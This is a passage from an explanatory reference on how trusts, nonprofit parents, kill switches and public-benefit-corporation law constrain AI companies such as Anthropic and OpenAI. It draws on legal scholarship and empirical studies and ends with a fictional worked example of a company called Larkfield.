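Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he sees it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees made their careers in global health, national security, central banking and physics. If ordinary votes count toward the kill switch, the trust will also lose protection just as it gains influence, because investors will no longer need the founders' special share to use the switch. A founder who sees the trust as the mission's long-term protector should worry most about this period, when the trustees may face shareholders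 without the founders' backing for the first time.

### OpenAI since October 2025

Override powers are much simpler at OpenAI because its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company. The foundation can also veto major transactions and halt releases through its safety committee, as Fried and Reiter explain. On all these matters, only other guardians have the formal power to overrule guardians. If the foundation had eight directors, five of them could make all of its decisions.

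All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the foundation's oversight because most of its directors are supervising themselves. If they approve a risky partnership as company directors and then have to consider vetoing it as foundation directors, they have already accepted the managers' case for it. The safety committee is better placed to disagree because its chair sits only on the foundation's board, but most of his colleagues sit on both. An outsider assessing the company should check how many directors the two boards share, since a second board with the same members adds very little oversight.

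Outsiders might also help to change the rules. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. The foundation's board and two elected officials would have to agree to that. This is a small group, but its members answer to different people, so their consent would be harder to get than a majority of one board.

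### Whether OpenAI's protections respond to the right events

A guardian whom nobody can overrule does little good if the trigger for her power never occurs. Goldblatt makes this criticism of OpenAI in his abstract on LexBlog. He calls its arrangements the most elaborate of their kind at any frontier AI developer but thinks they respond to the wrong triggers. PBC law was written for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with a public purpose and used the law to make room for profit. Goldblatt argues that this reversal causes three of the law's mechanisms to fail to work as intended.

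The law protects directors who give up some profit for the public, because the standard at an ordinary business is profit. At OpenAI the standard was the mission, so the same protection now covers directors who give up some of the mission for profit. For example, a director who favors paying customers over free access for schools can say she was balancing the company's interests.

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Without it, few sensible people would join a board. But a mission-controlled company needs above all to prevent careless decisions about its mission, and Goldblatt objects that the rule protects the directors who make them.

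The third is the duty to balance. To judge whether directors have balanced properly, a court needs a benchmark. Profit could once serve as a rough one for an ordinary company, and the mission could for a nonprofit. Goldblatt thinks no benchmark is left when a company has both a vague mission and a legitimate wish for profit.

The attorneys general's terms partly address this by ruling out balancing on safety and security. Goldblatt's argument about balancing is therefore strongest on everything else, such as prices, advertising and which research to fund. Much then depends on who decides whether something is a safety question. If managers decide first, they can keep many hard cases away from the committee.

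Goldblatt's point about triggers is harder to answer. A safety committee can halt a release because a release is an event that someone can put on its agenda. He lists three dangers that may never reach that agenda: steady commercial pressure, government demands that no company could resist, and executives who act without asking. Suppose managers move 5% of the remaining safety staff to product work every quarter. After two years the safety team has lost a third of its people, and the committee has received no proposal to block.

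Goldblatt's evidence is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026. By his account, Anthropic resisted the government's demands and OpenAI did not visibly do so, despite having the more elaborate governance structure. He concludes that the leaders' conviction made the difference. With only two companies, other explanations are possible, but the case is evidence against ranking companies by how many protections they have. Goldblatt still sees a use for structure, because it can expose a failure and give it consequences even when it can't prevent it.

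A company could also write triggers for gradual change. Its charter might require the guardians' consent whenever safety staff fall below a set share of the workforce, or whenever testing time drops by a quarter over two years. Managers could still meet these targets with weak staff or pointless tests, but they could no longer make cuts this large without approval.

### What a kill switch costs

A kill switch can remove guardians who are right as easily as those who overreach, since both may cost investors just as much money.

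Suppose a company's guardians intervene ten times over several decades. Seven of them each prevent 10 units of harm, and the other three each cause 10 units. To keep the example simple, the switch cancels individual interventions instead of ending the guardians' powers.

| Kill switch | Harm prevented by good interventions | Harm caused by bad ones | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 40 |
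| Cancels 80% of both kinds | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Cancels 80% of the bad and 20% of the good | 56 | 6 | 50 |

A switch that cancels the guardians' good and bad interventions equally often is worth having only if the guardians do more harm than good, and in that case the company would be better off without guardians. If they do more good than harm, the switch helps only when shareholders can tell good interventions from bad ones and care about the difference. Founders may still want an indiscriminate switch as insurance, because they can't know what the guardians will be like in twenty years.

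A high threshold can make the switch more selective. If using it takes 85% of the votes, shareholders with just over 15% can block it to save guardians they believe are right. This works if enough shareholders care about the mission and can judge what the guardians did. But if those shareholders simply admire the guardians, they can also save bad ones.

The switch also affects guardians even if no one ever uses it. Suppose a trustee could prevent 10 units of harm by blocking a launch, but doing so would create a 30% chance that shareholders abolish the trust. She expects the trust to prevent another 50 units of harm in the future, so blocking the launch would lose 15 units of that protection on average. Since this is more than the 10 units she would prevent now, she lets the launch go ahead. She would block it only if the chance of abolition were below 20%. Her reasoning is sound, but if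 every case is like this one, she will never act, and the company will drift just as it would under a timid trustee.

Fixed terms for trustees would cause less of this problem, since shareholders would have no reason to threaten trustees who were leaving anyway. A founder could also allow the switch to be used only during a short period each year, so that investors could not use it in anger the day after a blocked launch.

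### Secret terms, expiry dates and simple repeal

Nobody can identify the smallest group if the company keeps the rules secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this complaint long before the listing, arguing that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule the trust, on terms that outsiders couldn't check. Loops found signs of a second unpublished document, a voting agreement that may restrict which directors the trust appoints. If it does, the trust is less independent than the published charter suggests.

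Secrecy mostly affects the public and people deciding whether to join the company for its mission, who have to guess what the agreement says. A large investor can ask to see it before putting in a billion dollars, and the trustees know their own terms. A high threshold that outsiders can verify is therefore worth more than an even higher one they have to take on trust.

Expiry dates are predictable, which is an advantage but can also be a drawback. If a guardian's power ends in March, managers who want to launch a dangerous model can wait until April. The expiry of the founders' share at Anthropic depends on how many founders remain instead of a fixed date, but this gives the last few a reason to stay on when they should retire.

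A company's owners can sometimes simply repeal its public purpose. Musk's company xAI was a public benefit corporation and gave up that status. It had no trust or nonprofit parent to object, so its owners were free to drop the public purpose. Delaware's simple-majority rule makes such a change easy, although the board has to propose it first.

Four of Anthropic's seven directors could propose dropping its PBC status, and four of its seven founders could approve the change. Dario and Daniela Amodei are in both groups, so six people could be enough: the Amodeis, two more founders, the seventh director, and the third director elected with the founders' votes. The charter may require more. Popular AI reports that the employees' shares vote on "specified protections", which could include PBC status. Anyone relying on that status should check whether they do, because an employee vote would expand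 the group from six people to thousands.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

The founders' share protects the company well against market pressure. Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. At Anthropic, four founders could refuse such an offer, and they could also ignore an activist fund or a year of angry shareholders. If Goldblatt is right that conviction matters more than corporate form, keeping people with conviction in charge may be the most useful thing a governance structure can do.

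The founders' financial incentive to care about the mission is weaker than their pledges suggest. Each has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. A founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth around $25 billion at the first-day valuation, based on Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holding about 847 million shares, or roughly 5% of the company. After giving away 80%, a founder would keep about $5 billion, so a launch that raised the share price by 10% would still be worth about $500 million to them. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. That would reduce the temptation much further, but the founder would then be as free as a guardian to be careless with other people's money.

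According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and the individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. They may also differ from the public's, because founders who have spent years building a company can easily come to believe that whatever keeps it ahead is good for humanity. If they are wrong, neither investors nor the public can vote them out.

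Founder control replaces one unaccountable group with another, but at Anthropic the new group doesn't hold all the power. The founders cannot fill a majority of the board without the trust's cooperation, and the trust cannot dismiss them without the support of at least one director who needed the founders' consent or votes to join the board. This arrangement protects the mission well when outsiders threaten it and the founders want to defend it. It works less well when the founders are the problem, because the trustees then need help from the people they are trying to restrain.

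Founders could reduce this danger while staying almost as independent of the market. They could keep their 50.1% of the vote on takeovers and most other shareholder matters but give the trust sole power over the seventh director. The trust alone would then control four board seats, and shareholders would be no closer to controlling the company. Founders who have confidence in the trust should find this acceptable. If they refuse, they most likely want the trust's advice but intend to make the final decisions themselves.

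## Whether these structures change what companies do

Guardians can hold strong powers on paper without ever changing a decision. A structure matters if, for the sake of its mission, the company makes a costly decision that a similar company without the structure would not have made.

Suppose two developers each discover that a new model is good at writing malware. One has guardians and delays its launch by eight weeks, at a cost of $50 million a week. The other has no guardians. If it also waits eight weeks, the structure has made no visible difference. If it waits only two weeks, the structure may explain the first developer's six extra weeks of delay, which cost $300 million.

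The decision has to be costly because companies can do visible good for very little money. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) gives the example of Warby Parker, which donates a pair of glasses for every pair it sells, but of a cheaper type than those in its shops. Warby Parker was not a PBC when the paper was written, but by 2026 Boston 25 News listed it among the publicly traded ones. It was giving glasses away before it became a PBC, so the legal form can't be the reason it started.

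### Why the effect is hard to see

Founders who choose a protective structure probably cared more about the mission to begin with. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have founders who care a lot about safety, and 15 of those 20 adopt a protective structure, compared with 5 of the other 80. Suppose also that when safety requires a sacrifice, the founders who care a lot make it half the time and the others a tenth of the time, whether or not their company has the structure.

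| | Caring founders | Other founders | Expected sacrifices | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 companies with the structure | 15 | 5 | 8 | 40% |
| 80 companies without it | 5 | 75 | 10 | 12.5% |

Companies with the structure make the sacrifice more than three times as often, although in this example the structure does nothing.

Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing a company's decisions before and after it changes its legal form. For example, the software developer Veeva Systems went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. But a change in its leaders' priorities might explain both the conversion and any change in its decisions.

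Most of the relevant decisions are also private. A company that skips a test has no reason to announce it, though it has good reason to announce that it postponed a launch. Guardians may influence a company without acting, if managers drop a risky plan because they expect a veto. Anthropic's listing should make such decisions a little easier to see. Gadinis told Boston 25 News that investors will ask a listed company many more questions, and that it will answer partly to win their trust.

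Outsiders can directly observe one kind of costly decision, which is what a company's models refuse to answer. Kreps pointed out in the same report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models used to answer almost any question, including dangerous ones, and have become much more cautious. She wondered whether the companies would loosen these limits under competition from Chinese models that will probably tell users whatever they want. Researchers could put the same thousand dangerous questions to many companies' models every few months, along with some harmless ones to identify models that refuse too much. If ordinary companies' models became more permissive as competition grew and those of purpose-driven companies did not, that would be better evidence of the structures' effect than an announcement.

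### A cheap duty that most companies ignored

Research on benefit corporations has mostly measured things that are easier to count than sacrifices. The simplest is whether the companies write the reports the law requires. Most state laws follow a model act under which a benefit corporation must post an annual report on its website assessing its social and environmental performance against an outside standard.

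Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found that only eight of 100 active benefit corporations had a benefit report in July 2014. He had expected between 30% and 60% to have one. The 100 were those still active among the 123 benefit corporations formed in Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii by the end of 2012. Murray searched the websites of the 76 that had one and wrote to the other 24, all within a week so that companies would not hear about the search and rush to produce a report.

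Later counts also found low compliance. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) cites one count that found a single report across the websites of 697 Nevada benefit corporations, and more recent work in which most compliance rates were still well below 20%.

These results show that companies widely ignore a legal duty when nobody enforces it, but not that they neglected their missions. A bakery could train former prisoners every day and never write a report about it. Many of the companies were tiny, and some founders didn't know the rules. One told Murray that her company had no report because it had no revenue yet, though the law makes no such exception. A large AI developer with a legal department is unlikely to overlook a filing.

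A legal form that cannot get companies to write a report is a poor guarantee on its own. It might still get them to give up a billion dollars, since a decision that large attracts attention, while people may neglect a report because nobody reads it. Murray's method would not work for most Delaware PBCs, because Delaware lets them send their statement to shareholders only.

### What charters and investors reveal

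Fisch and Davidoff Solomon read the charters of 13 Delaware PBCs: the three then listed and ten of the largest funded by venture capitalists. They found only one purpose that an outsider could measure, the student lender MPower's promise of "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds". The insurer Lemonade, by contrast, aims to be "the world's most loved insurance company". Fisch and Davidoff Solomon acknowledge that their sample may not be representative. Nor can readers tell from a vague charter how managers behave, because it leaves them free to do a great deal for the mission.

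They looked only briefly at conduct and found mixed results. Kickstarter, a site where people raise money for creative projects, donates 5% of its profits to the arts and to fighting inequality. A survey they cite found that the 300 largest American companies gave about 1% of their pretax profits to charity. Kickstarter therefore seems to make a real sacrifice, though its founders might have done the same in an ordinary corporation. It also opposed its workers' successful attempt to unionize, and nobody can say how much that should count against its donations, given its promise to fight inequality.

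Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 with a certificate from B Lab, a private organization that promotes socially responsible business. After weak results, shareholders pressed for change, and the board replaced the chief executive and cut 8% of the staff. Etsy later gave up the certificate. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon take this as evidence that markets can easily overpower the PBC form. But Etsy had only planned to become a PBC and never did. The case therefore shows how investors can defeat a voluntary promise, but not whether the legal form would have made any difference.

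Dorff and colleagues studied investors, who have reason to judge the form carefully because their money is at stake. They found 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money between 2013 and 2019, in 707 funding rounds worth over $2.5 billion. Traditional venture capital firms were the largest group among the investors they could identify. PBCs that sell to consumers raised about $13.7 million each on average, compared with $6.6 million for the rest. This could mean that consumers reward a real commitment or that companies use the label to look good, and Dorff and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. A few companies also raised most of the money, so they strongly affect the averages. Without Lemonade, which sells insurance to households and raised $480 million, the consumer average would be about $8.7 million.

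*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) uses much better data. Chen and Mezzanotti identified every PBC registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024, more than 6,000, and compared them with ordinary Delaware companies. Among companies founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, versus 5.6% of ordinary companies. The gap narrows to 2.9 percentage points when they leave out companies that converted later and compare companies founded in the same year.

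Conversions are more revealing because researchers can observe the same company before and after the change. Among companies that became PBCs and raised venture capital, almost 80% converted after the first investment. Venture capitalists can usually veto a conversion, so they evidently did not mind it much. PBCs that raised venture capital also did at least as well as similar ordinary companies when their investors eventually sold their shares.

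Investors who care only about money would probably resist PBC status if it often forced companies to give up profit. It may rarely do so. Chen and Mezzanotti favor another possibility, that mission-driven founders find investors who share their goals. Venture firms that raise funds with a social aim invest more in PBCs afterwards. When states restricted public pension funds from considering anything besides financial returns, investment in local PBCs fell. These patterns suggest that some investors value the mission, but they do not show what companies did with the money. Chen and Mezzanotti note that nothing guarantees a PBC will be run differently from an ordinary company.

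Survival is also a poor measure of how much profit companies sacrifice for their mission. In *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, Staples and Sharma (2026) found that among California companies founded in 2012 and 2013, benefit corporations were slightly less likely to survive through 2025. Some may have closed because they gave up profit they needed, but others may have chosen harder businesses.

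All these studies concern the PBC form, which is the weakest of the structures used at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* argues that the law's default rules undermine the form's value as a commitment even at listed companies. A finding that PBC status changes little would therefore not show the same of a trust or a nonprofit parent. Foundation-owned companies are closer in structure to those arrangements, but most of the evidence on them comes from companies whose missions seldom conflict with profit.

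### The pauses and delays of 2026

Several AI developers paused training or held back models in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series.

Meta's delay makes these decisions harder to interpret, because Meta is an ordinary corporation with no guardians. It shows that a company can hold back a model without any structure to protect a mission. Anyone who credits Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation for their companies' restraint also has to explain why Meta delayed its model.

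To credit a structure with a decision, an observer needs to know who made the decision and what would have happened without the structure. A pause looks the same from outside whether managers, directors or guardians ordered it.

| Decision | Guardian power that could have mattered | Finding that would credit the structure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training | The foundation appoints the directors, who must put the mission first on safety | The directors insisted on the pause when managers wanted to continue |
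| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The committee halted it, or managers withdrew it because they expected a halt |
| Anthropic pauses training environments | The trust can replace the directors it elects | Those directors demanded the pause, or managers expected them to |
| Meta delays a Muse model | None | None, but a longer delay elsewhere for a similar danger would suggest that structure helped |

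Of these cases, the shelved release is the best test of a formal power, because it falls directly under the safety committee's authority to halt releases. Anthropic's trustees had no similar power over training, so they could have influenced the pause only indirectly.

It is also hard to tell whether guardians influenced a decision when they agreed with the founders, as when Anthropic held back Mythos. If the founders already wanted to wait, the trustees did not have to change anyone's mind, though they may have made it easier to keep waiting once customers began asking for the model.

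Even a real pause may be weak evidence that a company's guardians are effective if other pressures also favored pausing. Suppose a company with effective guardians would pause after a serious public security failure 90% of the time, and one with useless guardians would do so 75% of the time because its customers and the press would demand it. An observer who initially gave the guardians a 50% chance of being effective should raise that to only 55% after a pause. Carrying on would be much stronger evidence, and should lower the chance from 50% to 29%.

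### Safety frameworks and legal form

Companies' written safety policies allow a wider comparison. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI developers published frameworks for handling catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The scores below are theirs, but the grouping by company type is not.

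| Type of company | Overall scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With guardians | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% | 33.5% |
| Former PBC | xAI 16% | 16% |
| Listed companies or their subsidiaries | Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Naver 10% | 17% |
| Other private companies | G42 24%, Magic 11%, Cohere 8% | 14% |

The two companies with guardians have the two highest scores. If the scores were unrelated to structure or anything connected with it, the chance of that would be one in 66. But two companies are a very small sample, and these two are not independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies had written policies of this kind before the summit. Their shared history could explain the scores as well as their structures could.

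The detailed scores only partly fit the structural explanation. If guardians raise scores, companies that have them should do especially well on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic leads there with 49%, but OpenAI's 35% is below the 38% of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped G42 write its framework, so expert advice may raise a score as much as a guardian does.

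The scores also measure a company's written policy, which the company may ignore. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results its framework had promised. They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its pledge to pause. If companies with guardians can weaken a policy this quickly, a high score is weak evidence of a lasting commitment.

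Other raters have ranked companies differently. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues' most useful finding for understanding the 2026 pauses is that most frameworks use discretionary language about pausing development and leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Even an outsider who had already read every framework would often not have known whom to credit for a pause. Companies could easily fix this by naming the person or body that decides, and by recording whether the guardians asked for a pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

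### Other reasons for restraint

A company without guardians may hold back for several reasons, and each leaves a somewhat different pattern.

Fear of lawsuits should make companies most careful about harms with identifiable victims, such as an AI agent breaking into a bank's systems. It explains much less of their caution about a pandemic or a loss of control, where liability works least well. If a company is equally careful about both kinds of harm, liability is probably not the main reason.

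Customers can make restraint profitable. A hospital or a bank may prefer a supplier that tests thoroughly, so a company that delays a release to do more testing may be acting partly to win sales. This is a good explanation for delays that make a product more reliable, since customers notice reliability, but a weaker one for pauses in training, which most customers would hear about only if the company told them.

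Bad publicity may also make a company hold back for a while. A company that does so to repair its reputation will tend to act after newspapers report a failure and relax once they lose interest. One that acts on its own test results, before anyone outside knows of a problem, is more likely to be following its mission.

Governments clearly influenced the safety frameworks. All twelve companies in the comparison, whatever their legal form, had promised at Seoul to publish one, although six other companies had broken the same promise. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The eight-week delay in the malware example would cost $400 million, so the fine alone would hardly persuade a company to delay. But governments can also apply pressure in other ways, such as through contracts and the threat of stricter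 laws.

Founders' beliefs are the hardest explanation to separate from structure, because founders who worry about a danger both set up guardians and hold back dangerous models. Their beliefs also matter at ordinary companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can accept a delay that shareholders dislike, much as Anthropic's founders can. We can distinguish the effects of beliefs and structure only when founders and guardians disagree, or when the founders have left. Until then, caution at a company with careful founders provides little evidence of whether its guardians affect its decisions.

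By that standard, the clearest evidence that these structures change decisions comes from cases critics count as failures. Ordinary directors probably would not have dismissed Altman or announced the Ben & Jerry's boycott, although neither decision lasted.

This evidence is bound to make the guardians' record look worse than it is. Outsiders notice public fights between guardians and managers, but if a trustee privately persuades a chief executive to wait another month, the company may present the delay as the chief executive's own idea.

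## How to assess a new AI company

Outsiders rarely see guardians' quiet influence, so anyone judging a new company has to rely mostly on its documents, its finances and what insiders will say. The rival theories suggest what to look for. People who expect drift look at who can pressure the guardians, people who fear overreach look at who can correct them, and people who want regulation look at what rivals will do. The six questions below are based on these concerns. They are this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested them.

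An assessor should ask the questions about one specific decision, such as whether to delay a model that could help criminals write malware, because a company may have strong protection for that decision but none for another, such as cutting the safety team's budget.

### Six questions and where to find the answers

| Question | Document or fact that answers it | Discouraging answer |
|---|---|---|
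| Where will mission and profit conflict, and how much is at stake? | Risk factors in a prospectus, revenue by product, and funding that depends on sales | The most profitable product is also the most dangerous |
| Will guardians learn of the conflict in time? | The events managers must report to them, and their right to order tests and talk to staff | Managers choose what the guardians see |
| Will they want to act? | Who appoints and reappoints them, their shares and other jobs, and how they voted before | They hope for work from the company's main supplier |
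| Do they have the legal power? | The charter, bylaws, trust agreement and voting agreements | They need the vote of a director whom the founders chose |
| Can they withstand retaliation by staff, suppliers and investors? | Supply contracts, loan terms, cash, and the dates of employee share sales | One supplier could stop the company's work within a month |
| Will rivals undo the result? | Monthly tests of rivals' models for the same ability | A rival is three weeks behind |

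A company's own account of how it will make money is often the best guide to where the conflict will arise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in the newsletter thezvi, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. But when Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, it was worried mainly about models that could fully automate AI research. Its guardians will probably face their hardest decision over using AI to improve AI, because this work is central to both the company's business and its fears.

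The amount at stake is easier to estimate. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying one new model would cost less than that at first, because customers would keep paying for the older ones. It could eventually cost more if they switched permanently to a competitor.

An assessor can start with the board's committees to find out what guardians will hear. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust apparently elected both, so the trustees should have a fairly direct route to whatever the committee learns. The assessor could also ask which test results must go to the committee, and how long before a launch.

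Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers the company's progress in five areas, from solving technical safety problems to sharing AI's benefits, and closes with commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. Readers can check whether the trustees ever mention a missed target or a disagreement with managers. But they can learn little from an annual report about what the trustees knew in the week before a launch.

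Employees are often the first to know about a problem. Schuett and colleagues describe an engineer who finds a severe flaw in a model, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. They think an ethics board could give such people someone to contact, provided that staff know about the board and trust it. An assessor can test this by asking a few employees whom they would call.

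Willingness to oppose managers is harder to judge from documents, though the rules on appointment help. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit and appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee, so she can argue against a candidate before the trustees vote, although the notice requirement gives her no veto. A record of a trustee opposing managers on something expensive would be stronger evidence than any of these rules.

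The assessor needs the full rules on legal power to find the smallest group that could defeat the guardians on the decision in question. According to the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board. The word "generally" covers an important exception, since the trust needs the nominating committee's consent to fill or vacate one of its four seats. News summaries tend to omit such exceptions. According to the summary of Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions, so someone who read only the summary would overrate the trust's power.

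A listed company's exhibits, the contracts it files with its prospectus, help answer the question about retaliation. Anthropic filed 33, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss such a target, it might lose financing as well as sales. Zinner also found that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, even though their shares carry no general vote. He adds that the existence of these rights does not prove that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

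Suppliers have less leverage over a company with ample cash. By Zinner's account, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. It could pay that year's commitments from this money alone, which a young company with the same contracts could not do.

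Secondhand accounts of contracts need checking. Rijo reports that Amazon caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, but Zinner puts the stake at 14.6% of outstanding stock after the listing. The cap may count only certain shares, or the parties may have changed it. An assessor would need the definitions in the contract to resolve the discrepancy.

### How the chances multiply

Guardians protect the public only if they learn of a danger, want to act, have the power to act and withstand the reaction. The chance that all of this happens is

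chance of knowing × chance of being willing × chance of being empowered × chance of withstanding retaliation.

If the chances of success at the four steps are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, they multiply to 0.168. Protection then works about 17% of the time, even though the company does reasonably well at every step. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chances at any AI company.

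Improving a step that is already strong gains little. The result would rise only to 21% if these guardians always learned of a danger, but it would double to about 34% if they could always withstand retaliation. A cheap improvement to a strong step may still be worth making first. A company can give its staff a private line to the trustees for almost nothing, while a second cloud supplier might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

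Each chance is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.7 is the chance that guardians will want to act once they know of the danger, and an assessor who instead uses a general impression of their courage may get the wrong answer. Suppose a company is equally likely to have diligent or passive guardians. Diligent guardians learn of 90% of dangers and are willing to act on 90% of those. For passive guardians, both figures are 30%. Multiplying the averages, 60% for knowing and 60% for willingness, gives 36%. But the true chance that guardians both know and are willing is 45%, because guardians who learn of a danger are more likely to be diligent, and therefore more likely to be willing to act.

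Strengthening one step can also weaken another. Schuett and colleagues warn that if other teams rely on an ethics board to assess risks, they may assess them less thoroughly themselves. Adding a reviewer might therefore make guardians more likely to hear about known problems, but make the company less likely to discover problems in the first place.

Rivals come last in the calculation because they affect how much good a successful intervention does. Under the displacement formula, if rivals would cause half of the harm anyway, a 17% chance of stopping a launch prevents only about 8% of the expected harm.

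### What a mistaken intervention costs

Guardians who can stop a dangerous launch can usually stop a harmless one too. An assessor should therefore repeat the exercise assuming the guardians are wrong, and ask what harm their mistake would do and who could correct it.

Suppose a company plans ten dangerous launches and ten harmless ones over several years. Its guardians try to stop 56% of the dangerous ones (0.8 × 0.7) and mistakenly try to stop some of the harmless ones. Their attempts succeed 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). Stopping a dangerous launch prevents 10 units of harm, and stopping a harmless one deprives the public of 10 units of benefit.

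| Harmless launches they try to stop | Net benefit if 30% of attempts succeed | Net benefit if every attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 | 46 |
| 60% | −1.2 | −4 |

Legal power and the ability to withstand retaliation make good guardians more useful and bad ones more harmful. But information can also stop guardians from misjudging a harmless launch, so the multiplication above understates its value. A founder who isn't sure of her guardians' judgment should therefore improve their information before adding to their power.

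The damage from a mistake also depends on how long it lasts. If a mistaken delay costs $40 million a week and the board must review it after four weeks, the company loses up to $160 million. If nobody can reverse it until the trustees' one-year terms end, the loss could reach about $2.1 billion. Some mistakes are permanent, such as when a chief executive is fired over a misunderstanding and starts a rival company before anyone can correct it. The relevant documents are those that set out the rules on overriding a decision, the length of guardians' terms and any kill switch.

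### One fictional company, from founding to the founders' departure

Larkfield, a fictional company, makes AI that designs proteins for drugmakers. The same ability could help someone design a toxin. A trust chooses three of its seven directors, and shareholders elect the other four. Holders of 75% of all votes can end the trust's powers.

Larkfield's three founders start with 60% of the votes, and early investors have the other 40%. Employees' shares carry no votes. In each of three funding rounds, the company issues new shares that carry 20% of all votes after the round, which cuts every existing holder's percentage by a fifth. The founders' percentage falls from 60% to 48%, then 38.4%, and finally 30.7%.

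The chances below are invented, like the earlier ones. They concern one decision, whether guardians could delay a model that is too good at designing toxins. The last column shows the chances if the trust's directors could also veto the release of any such model, which raises the chance of being empowered to 0.8.

| Stage | Founders' votes | Knowing | Willing | Empowered | Withstanding | All four | All four, with a veto |
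|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 60% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 17% | 46% |
| Compute contract | 48% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9% | 23% |
| Employee share sale | 38% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5% | 13% |
| Listing | 31% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10% | 27% |
| Founders' departure | 0% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5% | 20% |

At the founding, Larkfield has 30 employees and no large supplier, so the trustees hear most of what happens and few people could retaliate against them. But the founders elect four directors, and the trust's three directors can only try to persuade those four. The founders also chose the trustees, mostly from people they already knew, so capture is the most likely failure. Larkfield could give the trust's directors the veto and ask a scientific academy to choose one of the trustees. Suppose the founders do neither because they trust themselves.

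A year later, a cloud supplier agrees to provide $3 billion of computing power over five years and buys all the new shares in the first round. The founders can no longer elect directors without an ally. The supplier also promises to lend Larkfield $500 million if its annual revenue reaches $300 million by December. Delaying a new model by three months would cost $60 million in sales and leave revenue at $240 million, so Larkfield would also lose the loan. Drift becomes more likely, because even a short delay now threatens the company's funding. Extending the deadline by the length of any safety delay would help, as would keeping the right to buy from a second supplier. If these changes raised the chance of withstanding retaliation to 70%, protection would work 15% of the time instead of 9%.

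In the third year, a fund buys the new shares in the second round and offers Larkfield's 300 employees $600 million for some of theirs, an average of $2 million each. Six weeks before the sale closes, an engineer discovers that users can easily get around the model's block on toxins. The board reviews a model only after someone reports a serious flaw, and her report could delay the sale for all her colleagues. If she keeps quiet, the review never starts, so a misfire becomes more likely. Larkfield could hold employee sales on fixed dates, so that a delayed launch would no longer cancel them, and let staff contact the trustees without telling their managers. Her colleagues would still want a high price. If these changes raised the chance of knowing to 0.8, the result would go from 5% to 8%.

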